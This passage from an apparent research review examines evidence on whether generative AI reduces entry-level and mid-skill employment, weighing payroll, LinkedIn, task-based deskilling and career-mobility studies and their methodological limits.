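Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet proposed the rise in interest rates as another cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The August revision supports their reply, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimate for the youngest workers at −17.8. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected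 office work.

Other researchers noticed that exposed jobs were losing ground before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, exposed young workers gained about 13 points on their peers during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, but the other 17 left them below their 2018 and 2019 level. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, though it doesn't rule out other long-running changes that hurt young workers.

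The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge this difference in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. The payroll study is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind at the firms it covers, but weak evidence of how large the effect is nationally.

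### Junior posts at firms that adopt AI

A second approach compares firms rather than occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job ads covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, or 3.7% of the total, and these firms had about 16% of the jobs.

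Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. The decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data, where people also left exposed jobs no more often than before. In both datasets, the people affected are mostly those who were never hired, much like the young people who stopped entering middle-wage work before 2018.

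The two researchers also studied changes within jobs by matching 1,000 firms' job ads to O\*NET's tasks. After 2023, AI adopters' junior ads became less likely to include tasks that AI can do, while their senior ads showed no similar change. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably move into junior ads. That counts against Autor's hope that AI will let less experienced people take on more expert work, at least in these firms' first two years with the technology.

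Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms that adopt AI may differ from the firms they are compared with in ways that also affect hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger answer that adopters and other firms showed no gap before adoption, and that adopters' junior hiring did not react differently to changes in interest rates. Lambert and Schindler, who also used online profiles and job ads, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

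The decline also began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work soon. They can't test this, but if it is right and AI progresses more slowly than employers expected, the decline may reverse.

The main weakness of Hosseini and Lichtinger's study for testing the missing middle hypothesis is how it groups jobs. Its data have seven levels of seniority, from entry level to senior executive, but it counts the lowest two as junior and the other five, from associate upwards, as senior. If a firm cut ten associates and added ten directors, its senior employment would not change. The middle levels are therefore part of the group that looks stable. The study's LinkedIn profiles probably also include few electricians and machinists.

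One result does show a gap in the middle, with juniors who graduated from mid-ranking universities losing more than those from the most and least prestigious ones. But this result groups people by where they studied, so it does not show that Zone 3 jobs lost more than others.

Fewer junior hires could create a shortage of mid-level workers later. Suppose a firm hires 20 people a year, who spend three years as juniors and six at mid-level, giving it 60 juniors and 120 mid-level workers. If it cuts hiring to 16 a year, the junior group shrinks to 48 within three years, while the mid-level group stays at 120. The mid-level group then falls by four people a year until it reaches 96 in the ninth year. If firms promote from within, a cut that began in 2023 would hardly have reduced mid-level employment by 2026.

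### Jobs that get easier or harder

AI can also change the skill a job requires without changing how many people do it. The job is deskilled if the tasks left to people are easier on average than the old mix, and upskilled if they are harder. Anthropic's January 2026 report estimated which of the two AI would cause by removing every task that appears in Claude's usage records and averaging the schooling the remaining tasks require. The removed tasks need more schooling than average, so the estimated overall effect is deskilling.

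The direction varies by occupation, as in Autor and Thompson's account of expertise.

| Occupation | Tasks removed (years of schooling) | Tasks left (years of schooling) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7), reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production (13.5) | Deskilling |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5), working out costs (13.4) | Printing tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) | Deskilling |
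| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), comparing rents (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architects, meeting boards | Upskilling |

If the four listed tasks were a travel agent's whole job and took equal time, the average education required would fall from 12.6 years to about 11.8. For technical writers, it would fall from about 15.6 years to 13.6, or roughly from a bachelor's degree to an associate's degree, which would normally put the job in Zone 3. Deskilling at the top could therefore add jobs to the middle, contrary to the dip claim, though O\*NET might take years to move the occupation to Zone 3.

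The estimate assumes that a task disappears completely if at least 15 of the sampled conversations involved it, even though Claude failed on about a third of college-level requests and someone has to check its work. It also assumes that workers take on no new tasks. Anthropic's researchers point out that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so experts who can judge its output may become more valuable.

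The measure of skill, which a model predicts from each task's wording, works especially poorly for mid-skill trades. Connecting wires to circuit breakers, for example, gets a low score, though it takes considerable expertise. Suppose half of an electrician's work were wiring, rated at 12 years, and half were estimates and paperwork, rated at 14. If AI took over the estimates and paperwork, the average would fall from 13 to 12 and the job would look deskilled, even though the electrician would spend all day on the part that takes an apprenticeship to learn.

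### Gateway jobs and career ladders

For people without degrees, a mid-level job often matters as a step towards a better one. A Brookings report with Opportunity@Work sorts occupations by their place in these careers. Origin jobs, such as cashier and receptionist, are easy to enter. Gateway jobs pay more and teach skills that employers in better-paid occupations want. Destination jobs are where successful careers commonly lead. A cashier might become a customer service representative, then a sales representative or a payroll clerk. Over the past ten years, more than 23 million workers without four-year degrees have moved between occupations on routes to higher pay.

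Nearly 11 million workers without degrees hold Gateway jobs in the top quarter of occupations on Anthropic's measure of AI use, and six occupations account for almost 8 million of them. Many of these jobs are clerical or administrative, and women often hold them. Only 51% of the routes from Gateway to Destination jobs avoid high exposure to AI.

Some gateway jobs are outside Zone 3. Customer service representatives, for example, are in Zone 2, but they can move into jobs such as payroll clerk, which was in Zone 3 in 2025. If AI closed this route, Zone 3 might keep all its jobs while people without degrees found it harder to get into them. AI could also make such moves easier. The Brookings report suggests that it might help tax preparers and computer support specialists learn faster and so qualify for better-paid work.

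Justin Heck, who co-wrote the report, told a Senate committee that AI can disrupt these routes without displacing workers. Suppose a Gateway occupation has 1,000 workers. In a normal year, 100 of them move up and employers fill their places from below. If employers offering better pay stop recruiting there, perhaps only 20 move up, and 20 people take their places. The occupation still has 1,000 workers at the same pay, but each year 80 fewer people move up and 80 fewer enter from below.

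Something like this happened with industrial robots. Brookings also published research on "career value", an estimate of a worker's lifetime earnings based on their current occupation and local job market. Between 2000 and 2015, Americans became less likely to change occupation, and moves into better-paid jobs declined more than moves into worse-paid ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research, one extra robot per 1,000 workers lowers expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5%. About a third of that loss comes from fewer moves into better-paid jobs, which a study of current pay would miss. Robots do different work from language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI.

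There is also some evidence on office jobs exposed to AI. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues used the US household survey for 2018 to 2024 and followed people who changed occupation over a year. They included only occupations with high AI exposure, grouped by whether they were officially projected to grow, stay stable or decline over ten years. They conclude that people who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining one as a growing one.

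That figure overstates how trapped these workers are, because it compares their odds with those of people leaving stable occupations and adjusts for the size of each destination. In the raw counts, 38% of those who left declining occupations entered another declining one and about 28% entered a growing one, a ratio of about 1.4. A typical 35-to-56-year-old with a high school diploma who left a declining occupation had a 43% chance of moving to a better-paid occupation if the new one was growing, and a 30% chance if it was also declining.

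Song and colleagues also rely on occupation averages, even though they are trying to see what those averages hide. They count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5% higher than the old one's, regardless of what the person earned. Someone who left a low-paying job in a high-paying occupation for a better-paying job in a lower-paying occupation would count as moving down. Their data also begin four years before ChatGPT, so much of the movement they describe cannot be due to generative AI.

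### From occupations to people, trends and new jobs

Researchers can't tell from occupation data alone what happened to individual workers. If paralegals' share of jobs fell while lawyers' share rose, some paralegals might have become lawyers, retired or lost their jobs, or law firms might have hired fewer new paralegals. To tell these apart, researchers need records that follow the same people from job to job and include their rank, pay and AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard had most of this for Denmark, but only up to December 2024. American payroll records follow individuals, but the studies based on them infer AI's influence from workers' occupations instead of asking workers what they use.

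A single comparison also gives little evidence about the direction of change. Showing a trend requires repeated measurements with the same occupation codes, exposure scores and firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* keeps updating the payroll results by age and exposure, so it could show whether the gap for young workers keeps widening. It can't yet show a trend for the middle because it doesn't divide workers by Job Zone.

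Two delays would distort even a good trend line. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, and compares employment at existing and new firms across American industries from 1978 to 1998. A sample of established firms, such as ADP's, would therefore tend to show the losses first. Losses in mid-level jobs may appear later, if those jobs shrink only when smaller groups of juniors reach them. Figures from 2026 could then overstate the lasting loss of jobs overall and understate the loss in the middle. Records that include new firms and each worker's rank would help separate the two delays.

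Existing job titles are also a poor guide to the jobs AI may create. At least 18% of American workers have roles that did not exist before 1970, according to the NOMIS Foundation's summary of research by Autor and his co-authors. Exposure scores leave out work that nobody does yet, and O\*NET can be slow to record even existing work. Its task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026, as Chen and colleagues observe, while programmers' work changed a great deal.

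Monthly job ads can show new titles and tasks as employers start to ask for them. But an ad shows only what an employer wants, so researchers would also need pay records and surveys of the people hired to find out how much training the new jobs require and whether any of them are mid-skill.
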